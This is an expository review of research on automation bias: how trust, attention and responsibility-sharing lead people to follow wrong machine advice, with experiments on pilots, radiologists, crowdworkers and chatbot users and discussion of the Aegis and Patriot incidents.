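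Parasuraman and Manzey described complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust" in the system. They did not treat attention and trust as competing explanations, since in their view operators look away from the gauges partly because of what they believe about the machine.

### Belief that exceeds the facts

The most influential account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. In the model, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Operators may also rely on an aid they distrust because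 they are too busy to manage without it, so reliance alone is poor evidence of trust.

Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can fail to match a machine's abilities. They call overtrust poor calibration. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in ability barely affect it, as when an operator trusts a 70 per cent accurate aid almost as much as a 99 per cent accurate one. It lacks specificity when someone trusts a whole system instead of the particular functions that deserve it. Admiral Less's confidence in Aegis, which could track aircraft but not identify their type, may be an example. Lee and See also discuss distrust, citing paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

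People can overtrust a machine because of its reputation or their good experiences with it. Explanations can have the same effect. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants trusted the aid more after learning why it might err.

If overtrust causes automation bias, the people who trust a machine most should make the most errors, and they should keep making them even when they can see contrary evidence. Correcting their opinion of the machine should reduce the errors. Klingbeil's trust game fits this account, because players went against their own assessment when they thought the advice came from an AI.

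Skitka's flight task fits this theory less well. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its instructions were correct, but the students put both figures at about 82 per cent on average. They underrated the aid by that measure, yet they still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. They gave these estimates after the task, when some may have noticed the errors, so they might have rated the aid higher while using it. Even so, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate, so a student who believed the aid was wrong about one time in five had no reason to prefer it to the gauges.

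### Responsibility shared with a machine

People often make less effort in a group than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. According to the responsibility account, an operator similarly treats an automated aid as a colleague whose job is to watch the gauges, and so stops watching them.

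In the flight task, students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more omission errors (0.44). No other attitude was as closely associated with commission errors. But there were only 39 students, and they answered these questions after the task, so those who had been following the aid throughout may only have been describing what they had done.

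The cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues is better evidence because the participants were professional pilots. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to check the automation against other sources and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back over their data, and pilots who feel accountable may be more careful in other ways.

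In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings argued that a decision aid that can harm people may act as a "moral buffer" that distances its users from the consequences of their actions. She argued that the danger is greater if users regard the interface as a legitimate authority. She offered this as a warning to designers rather than as an experimental finding.

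Fear of blame can also lead people to defer to a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being labelled overprescribers, which could damage their reputations or even lead them to lose their licences. A doctor who follows the software to avoid this has not handed responsibility to it, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias.

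### When belief in the computer matters

The best evidence for separating trust from lack of vigilance comes from two sets of results that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. In early experiments by Skitka and colleagues, participants could easily see all the relevant data, and their belief that computers make better decisions than people strongly predicted whether they made commission errors, which means obeying a recommendation that the data contradicted. In a 2000 paper, the same group found only a fairly weak relationship between that belief and commission errors. They argued that when information is harder to obtain, vigilance and effort matter far more than beliefs about computers.

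This makes sense if the two situations call for different decisions. Someone who can see a reading that contradicts the computer must choose which to believe, and a high opinion of computers will influence that choice. Someone who would have to look for the reading usually never faces the choice. The pattern suggests that overtrust explains much of the strong form of automation bias, in which people follow the machine after seeing the evidence, while shortcuts or scarce attention explain most of the weak form.

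The weak relationship between belief in the computer and errors when the data were hidden also counts against overtrust as a general explanation. If people failed to search for contrary evidence because they thought highly of the computer, we would expect belief to predict errors just as well when the data were hidden as when they were visible. The result suggests that something other than trust keeps people from searching. But this is a comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied only how easily people could see the data.

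The flight task shows how hard it is to measure the relevant belief. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid's messages. Students who agreed that the aid had helped them respond more accurately made more commission errors (r = 0.59). But students with the aid did respond more accurately overall than students without it, so agreeing was not a sign of overtrust. A better measure is how often students thought the aid had given a wrong instruction. According to Skitka's table, those who gave higher estimates made fewer commission errors, as the overtrust account predicts, though she describes the opposite relationship in her commentary.

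### Why a more accurate aid can produce more errors

Improving an aid reduces the number of wrong recommendations but may also reduce the share of them that the operator catches. In a hypothetical example, an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a wary operator catches 70 of its 100 errors and follows the other 30. The manufacturer then improves the aid until it is right in 950 cases, but the operator now checks much less and catches only 10 of the 50 errors. The operator therefore follows 40 wrong recommendations, 10 more than before, even though the aid makes half as many errors.

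Improving an aid need not let more errors through. When an aid's errors halve, the number that get through rises only if the share that the operator follows more than doubles. In the example, that share rose from 30 to 80 per cent. If the operator had instead caught 25 of the 50 errors, only 25 would have got through, and the improvement would have been worthwhile. Operators who seldom need to judge cases for themselves may also lose the skill to do so, and the share could then go on rising after the aid has stopped improving.

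All four explanations are compatible with the finding that operators check reliable machines less, so that finding does not show which one is correct. A short cut that nearly always works becomes a habit, checks that find no errors come to seem a waste of attention, trust grows with good performance, and people leave more of the work to a capable partner.

### When deference is rational

Checking less may also be the right choice. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and an operator who checks its answers catches 60 per cent of its errors. Because there are only two possible answers, catching an error also corrects it. In 1,000 cases the aid makes 50 errors and the operator corrects 30 of them. This would raise accuracy to 98 per cent if the operator never overturned a right answer, but operators sometimes will.

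| | No checking | Checking overturns 2% of right answers | Checking overturns 5% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Right answers overturned | 0 | 19 | 47.5 |
| Correct decisions in 1,000 | 950 | 961 | 932.5 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 96.1% | 93.25% |

An operator who overturns 2 per cent of the aid's right answers does better than one who accepts every answer, but an operator who overturns 5 per cent does worse. The break-even point is 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2 per cent. In general, if the aid is right with probability *r* and the operator catches a share *c* of its errors, checking improves accuracy only when the operator overturns less than *c*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* of the right answers. With the same 60 per cent catch rate, this limit falls from 15 per cent for an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time to 0.6 per cent for one that is right 99 per cent of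 the time.

The same figures apply to an operator who thinks, after examining the evidence, that the aid is wrong. At the 5 per cent rate, the operator disagrees with the aid in 77.5 cases out of 1,000, and the aid is right in 47.5 of them, or 61 per cent, so deferring is the better choice. At the 2 per cent rate, the operator disagrees in 49 cases and the aid is wrong in 30 of them, also 61 per cent, so the operator should overrule it. Two operators could therefore see the same contrary evidence and both defer, with only one of them making a mistake. Identifying which one requires a record of how often each operator's objections turned out to be right.

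Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the 5 per cent rate, checking prevents 30 wrong acceptances but causes 47.5 wrong rejections. It is still worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot verify in a reasonable time. They object to deference when the operator's evidence shows that the system is wrong in the case at hand. The calculation uses averages, so it does not resolve that objection. An operator whose doubts are usually unfounded may still have an excellent reason for one of them, such as a reliable instrument that plainly contradicts the system.

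Skitka's students had reason to reject the aid's instruction every time it was wrong, because the gauges were always right. Simply obeying the aid would have produced about 88% correct responses, almost as many as students with the aid achieved and more than students managed without it. But students who read the gauges correctly before responding would have caught the aid's errors without overturning any of its right answers. The only good reason not to check was that looking at the gauges took attention away from the moving target.

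### An experiment to separate the accounts

Counting errors cannot show which explanation is right, because they all lead to the same error. An experimenter would also need to ask operators beforehand how often they expected the aid to be wrong, and then track where they looked. The aid would recommend one action while a reliable gauge on the same screen indicated a different one, so that a preference for acting could not favour either the aid or the gauge. Operators would have plenty of time and no other task.

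If competing demands on attention were the whole cause, errors should almost disappear under these conditions. If operators looked at the gauge, could report its reading correctly and still erred, overtrust would be the most likely explanation, especially if those who obeyed the aid had expected the fewest errors from it. Operators who never looked at the gauge would need a further test. The experimenter could tell some of them that the aid erred more often than they had expected, tell others that they alone would answer for the result, and tell the rest nothing. If only the warning about errors made operators look, they had been trusting the aid too much. If only the message about responsibility did, they had been leaving the responsibility to the aid. If neither worked, the short cut would be the best remaining explanation.

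## Does resemblance to human intelligence make people trust machines?

If overtrust explains some automation bias, something must lead people to overestimate the machine. One possible cause is its resemblance to a thinking person. When a machine does one thing that normally requires thought, such as holding a conversation or naming an approaching threat, people may assume it has the rest of a person's judgement, including the ability to notice when something is wrong. An operator who believed this would see little need to check, because they would expect the machine to flag an odd reading as a competent colleague would.

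People who talk fluently about a subject usually know something about it and can recognise an absurd answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the attribution of human qualities to things that are not human, traces a version of this idea to Descartes. He held that using words appropriately in any circumstance was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, so fluency is no longer good evidence of the other abilities a fluent person would usually have.

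A rival explanation is that people trust machines because machines seem unlike people. A computer does not get tired or take sides, and it gives exact figures. Either belief could lead an operator to obey a wrong recommendation, but only the resemblance explanation implies that giving a machine a name or a voice should increase trust. The two explanations also predict different effects on trust when a machine makes a visible mistake.

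### ELIZA and computers as social actors

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's phrases into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" to mean reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify.

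The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program but still responded to it socially. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, cites a review finding that users attribute beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledge have none, especially when the system produces language and responds to what they type. But her story is weak evidence about trust in a machine's judgement, because people also confide in diaries, and ELIZA gave no advice that anyone could wrongly follow.

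It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues cite, argue that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but survives a conversation with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can also become less accurate over a long conversation. Where the models stay consistent, their consistency may strengthen the ELIZA effect without making it more justified.

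In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, argued that people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it, a view known as "computers are social actors". In one experiment by Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer they had just worked with. They rated it more kindly when they answered the questions on that computer than on a different one, as if they were being polite to it.

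People who are polite to a machine won't necessarily obey it, but another experiment measured something closer to trust. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article written as the web was spreading, describes how researchers labelled one technology a "specialist" and another a "generalist". People found the "specialist" more credible, although only the label differed. They seem to have treated the label as they would a person's professional title, without any voice or face to prompt them.

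### Cars with names and friendlier chatbots

The best-known experiment on human-likeness and trust used a driving simulator. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) compared people who drove an ordinary car, people whose car drove itself, and people whose self-driving car also had a name, a gender and a voice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*, people with the humanlike car reported trusting it more. They also stayed calmer during a simulated accident, as measured by heart rate, and blamed the car less afterwards. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that General Motors had funded the work because carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over control.

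A car's name doesn't affect how well it drives, so the experiment is good evidence that superficial cues can raise trust. It is not evidence about automation bias, because nobody had to decide whether to follow a wrong instruction. Heart rate is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but a calm passenger would not necessarily ignore a warning sign.

People's stated trust in machines often differed from their behavior in experiments that recorded both. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which people received advice from what they perceived as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They tended to report more trust in the more humanlike agents, but whether they followed the advice depended mainly on how good it was.

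People may trust robots more when the robots seem human. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on machine translation, cites a 2020 experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance. Anthropomorphism may not have caused either, though, because people who already liked a robot might both see it as more human and do what it suggested.

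The largest experiment on chatbots found that humanlike design had almost no effect on trusting behaviour. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave some versions a human name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. Separately, they made some versions warmer and had them ask more personal follow-up questions. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

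People rated the version with both sets of changes 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real incentives. The average amounts for the two versions were almost identical, differing by 0.002 of a standard deviation, and further tests ruled out all but a small effect. Stated trust rose in Brazil and fell in Japan for some versions, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about national differences because each version had only about 100 people per country.

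Their explanation is that the changes made the chatbot seem more human but not more intelligent or competent, so people had no new reason to rely on it. However, the conversations were about everyday matters such as food, and entrusting points to an AI is different from acting on its diagnosis.

### Companions, tools and machines

Describing a system differently can make it seem more human, even when the system hasn't changed. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed three groups short videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, and showed a fourth group no video. Among the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Their average rating was 2.76 on a seven-point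 scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. But they did not trust the output more. They rated their trust at 4.31 out of seven, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video.

In a second experiment, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers after reading a response from a fictitious language model. Half the responses gave the wrong answer, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised people's opinion of the model's mental capacities, but it did not make them more likely to follow its answers. In all four groups, between 74 and 77 per cent of people's answers matched the model's.

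Participants followed wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Most of this was not automation bias, because Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided, so participants had little evidence against the model. The self-contradictory responses are a better test, because the text itself contained a sign of error. People agreed with 62 per cent of those, compared with 85 per cent of the consistent ones. Someone who ignored the response and guessed would have agreed half the time.

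People who had watched the machine video agreed with fewer of the self-contradictory responses (57 per cent) than other participants did, but trusted consistent responses just as much. A mechanical description may therefore encourage people to notice errors, although a humanlike description did not make them less likely to notice them.

### Intelligence and feelings

Seeming human could mean seeming clever or seeming to have feelings, and the difference matters for trust. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often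 as the people receiving it. When it contradicted them, they switched 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental abilities on a scale from 1 to 100. Those who rated it as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who rated it as more capable of feelings took it slightly less often. People who thought it more likely to be conscious said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more (−0.10). Researchers who had asked only about trust would have concluded that believing a machine is conscious encourages reliance on it.

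The ratings also give some support to the idea that people who see one ability in a machine assume it has others. Participants who rated ChatGPT highly for communication tended to rate it highly for memory, knowledge and decision-making too. This did not extend to every human trait, since the average rating was 59 for intellectual abilities and 12 for emotions. But the correlation between the ability ratings does not show that one belief produced the others. Colombatto and colleagues also did not ask participants whether ChatGPT would notice that something was wrong, the ability that matters most for automation bias.

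How many people report such beliefs depends on how researchers ask. In a survey in ten countries by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75 per cent of people rated a chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when a questionnaire raised the subject. When the same people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, while far more mentioned the flow of the conversation or the speed of its replies.

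In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how capable, warm and empathetic a chatbot was across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. Competence increased trust but not how human the chatbot seemed, while warmth increased both. These measures were again people's own reports. Along with the population questions, the results suggest that resemblance encourages reliance mainly when it makes a machine look capable, which a name or a friendly manner often fails to do.

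### Fluent, long and confident answers

Language models can look capable just because of how they write. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the text did not convey.

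Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54 per cent at this with long explanations and 57 per cent when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to matter. Such phrases lowered people's confidence. In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, and people's confidence was then a better guide to which answers were correct.

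This did not improve participants' own answers, because they lacked the knowledge to do better. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows misplaced confidence more clearly than automation bias. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and a newer one would make fewer errors on such questions, but the effect of length comes from the readers.

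In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent AI models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. The models included suitable warnings in at least 92 per cent of responses when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when asked for practical advice based on the same statistics. Okumura did not test how people reacted, but readers who take the absence of warnings as a sign of certainty would be misled most often when seeking advice on what to do.

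A chatbot's manner, as well as its wording, may affect trust. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design, reports that cues such as friendly greetings and typing animations can improve trust, especially when they match what the system can do. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personality styles and found that people thought some were more competent than others, but the differences in overall trust were too small to rule out chance.

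Experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Freire and colleagues describe, come closest to automation bias. The researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles designed to suggest a tempting wrong answer, and an AI assistant they could consult. When the assistant was wrong, people did worse than those without one, and consulting it made them more confident even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Participants could in principle have found contrary evidence by working through the puzzle. The experiments did not vary how human the assistant seemed, so a plain calculator with the same faults might have misled people just as often.

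### Trust in machines for being unlike people

Early writers on computing usually assumed the rival explanation. *Credibility and Computing Technology* collects their claims that people were "in awe" of computers, thought them "faultless" and saw an "aura of objectivity" around them, but found no solid evidence that people believed computers more than other people. The studies that had tested this directly found computers no more credible than human experts, and sometimes less. Those who worried about the public's faith in computers may have overestimated it.

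Dzindolet and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2002. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Dzindolet's team asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would perform the same decision task. Before seeing either at work, most people expected the automated aid to do much better. Such predictions reflect what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines will perform perfectly or nearly so.

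The two sets of results are compatible if people's expectations depend on the task and on the human alternative. A human expert can offer experience and discretion, which people may not expect from a computer. A human assistant doing a repetitive task mainly offers accuracy, and people expect a machine to be more accurate. This might also explain why the tool video in Chen and colleagues' experiment produced more stated trust than the companion video, since people may want factual answers from something more like a reference book than a friend.

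### Why trust can collapse after one error

When people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, a single mistake can undermine that expectation. They already expect colleagues to make mistakes, so one more changes little. A machine's mistake may also suggest a permanent fault. A tired colleague may do better tomorrow, but people expect a machine to do the same thing every time and therefore to repeat the mistake.

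An invented example shows how large the difference can be. An operator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a machine works properly and errs once in 1,000 cases, and a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty and errs once in five. The operator also thinks a colleague probably errs once in ten cases, with a 10 per cent chance that the figure is one in five. The operator then sees both make a mistake on the first case.

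| | Machine | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if working well (90% chance) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Error rate if worse than it seems (10% chance) | 20% | 20% |
| Expected error rate before the mistake | 2.1% | 11% |
| Chance of the worse rate after the mistake | 96% | 18% |
| Expected error rate after the mistake | 19% | 12% |

Although the operator reasoned correctly throughout, he or she went from judging the machine much more reliable than the alternative to judging it less reliable. This loss of trust is a bias only if the operator's starting beliefs were wrong, or if the machine's later successes fail to restore trust. Psychologists studying algorithm aversion have found that people abandoned systems after seeing them err, even when the systems still outperformed human judgement.

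Evidence from early computer systems is mixed. *Credibility and Computing Technology* concludes that small errors do disproportionate damage to a computer's credibility. However, in one study it cites, drivers did not dismiss a navigation system even when its error rate was as high as 30 per cent. Drivers in an unfamiliar place may have had no better source. The article also reports that a computer can regain credibility by giving good information for some time or by repeating an identical error, which users learn to allow for. A machine with a predictable fault is still consistent, and people value consistency in machines. But many users will have stopped using the computer before it regains credibility.

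Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 study by de Visser and colleagues in which people who saw an agent make errors lost trust in it more slowly if it was humanlike. This is consistent with people forgiving such a machine as they would a colleague. But *Humanizing Machines* warns that humanlike cues backfire when a conversation shows that the machine lacks an ability they implied. A friendly voice might make people more forgiving of a small error but more disappointed by a basic misunderstanding.

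None of this offers much protection against automation bias, because people have to notice an error before it can reduce their trust. More than a third of the advice in the population experiment was wrong, but the task did not reveal the correct answers, and people accepted as much conflicting advice in the second half as in the first. People can also obey an aid they underrate, as the students in Skitka's flight task did.

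### Labels on Aegis and Patriot

Either explanation can be applied to Aegis and Patriot only by inference, because the experiments used cars, robots and chatbots. Neither weapon system had a personal name, a conversational voice or a friendly manner, so most research on human-likeness has little bearing on them. But both displayed labels that looked like a person's conclusions. Patriot's computer labelled a Tornado an anti-radiation missile because its track matched broad criteria, but the crew may have assumed that the computer had considered what a thoughtful officer would, including whether a friendly aircraft might be descending towards its base.

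Freire and colleagues cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning about programmers' "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then feeling that the program understands. But such wording appears to have only a small effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), participants chose between mental and mechanical descriptions of systems. When asked about personal trust, they preferred wording that presented the system as a thinker in 56.5 per cent of 642 choices, and showed no reliable preference for wording that presented it as an agent. An effect this small could not by itself explain why the crew fired on Flight 655.

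The belief that machines outperform people fits Patriot somewhat better. The Army valued the automatic mode because it was faster than a person. But the Army also trained crews to trust the system, and a soldier can follow that training without any general belief about machines. The standby order after the loss of the Tornado is weak evidence that trust collapsed, since any responsible commander would have taken precautions after two deaths.

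An operator on the Vincennes applied the label "F-14", but the newspaper description of Aegis as artificial intelligence implied that the system could make that kind of judgement. Admiral Less may have similarly assumed that because Aegis could track aircraft, it could also identify them. But people can make this mistake about a machine that doesn't resemble a person, just as a buyer might assume that an accurate watch is also waterproof.

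The belief that machines are precise does not explain any better why the Vincennes fired. Rogers's adviser did not check his console when he heard a shouted report that the plane was descending, as someone who trusted computers for being exact and unaffected by fear would have done.

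## What controlled experiments have found

Experimenters can give many people the same wrong automated advice and compare them with others who receive right advice, no advice, or the same advice from a person. Pilots, students, radiologists, pathologists, teachers and members of the public have all followed wrong recommendations in such experiments, some while contrary evidence was visible. Published error rates range from 3.9 per cent to about 80 per cent, in large part because researchers counted different things.

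### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

In the 1992 checklist study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire, and 75 per cent of those with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one. The automation therefore probably accounts for about two-thirds of the errors in the automated-checklist group.

These percentages mean little without the number of crews, because the pilots in a cockpit decide together. The figures would be exactly the same if three of four crews erred with the automated checklist and one of four erred with the other. With groups that small, even if four of the eight crews were bound to err with either checklist, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the automated group about one time in four. Unless the groups were much larger, the study gave early evidence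 of a possible problem but not a reliable measure of its size.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a flight task, and about half of them had an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 40 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted the aid, so these errors show reliance on automation despite contrary evidence more clearly than those in most later experiments.

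### Radiologists and pathologists

In the best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

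| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 misleading mammograms, the inexperienced readers rated about 2.4 correctly on average and the very experienced readers about 5.5. These were specialists who had the images in front of them, so the errors are hard to attribute to ignorance, at least in the senior group. However, the figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If an inexperienced reader would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly alone, right advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 40. If the unaided figure was 40 per cent, right advice added 40 points and wrong advice took away 20.

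In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the nine readers were split into three groups, one unusually trusting or stubborn reader could have changed a group's result substantially.

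In both experiments the AI suggested something false. Radiologists also make omission errors, when the AI fails to mark something that is there. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities they caught, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the finding. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked at the images less often and for less time in these cases. This drop in attention, which counting errors could not have revealed, is direct evidence for the weak form of automation bias.

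The pathology experiment concerns the strong form. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked the 28 experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to judge the share of tumour cells in the same 20 images twice, two weeks apart, first alone and then with a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the others. It helped overall, and without a time limit the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

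Rosbach and colleagues found automation bias in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or 7 per cent, but this rate depends on a threshold. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. An expert who moved from 24 to 26 per cent under the influence of a wrong AI estimate would therefore count as biased, while one who moved from 30 to 60 would not. Some experts would also have crossed the threshold on a second viewing without AI, because people do not repeat their estimates exactly. No group did the task twice unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 38 changes happened for this reason.

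In a second analysis, which does not use the threshold, the experts' final estimates gave an average weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. Research on advice-taking suggests that it is sensible to give about half the weight to an independent and well-meaning adviser, so the average alone is not evidence of bias. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although by less.

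All these counts assume that the researchers know the right answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much the results can depend on this assumption. People labelled medical images, then saw an AI's output and could change their decisions. Judged by the dataset's original labels, they corrected 184 wrong decisions and changed 59 right ones to wrong. The researchers then rescored the decisions on the 27 unambiguous images against an independent standard, and found 61 changes for the better and 40 for the worse. The share of changes for the worse rose from 24 to 40 per cent. Part of this rise comes from dropping the ambiguous images, so it cannot all be attributed to faulty labels.

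### Crowdworkers checking an AI's figures

Much AI output goes to people whose whole job is to approve or correct it. To study this work, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 online workers to check carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the proposed figures themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, each with one proposed figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the proposed figures were wrong.

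Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, as the short-cut explanation of automation bias would predict. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the other workers. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for the workers' other characteristics.

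Detection rates depended heavily on the kind of error. Workers spotted 82 per cent of misprints, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Those rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but many workers may not have understood them. One proposal was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can report emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21 per cent of workers handled it correctly, which, like the 31 per cent rate for rule-breaking errors, is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

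Contrary to expectation, workers who saw three correct proposals at the start treated the next seven no differently from those who saw three wrong ones. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no difference. But among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been better at the task for some other reason. The experiment also had no group that worked without proposals, so it cannot show whether the AI's errors made people less accurate than they would have been alone.

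### Identifying aircraft

Two surveys used a task closer to those on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked them to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or as still in training, and was right or wrong at random.

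People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion in the first group, automation bias in the second and well-judged reliance in the third.

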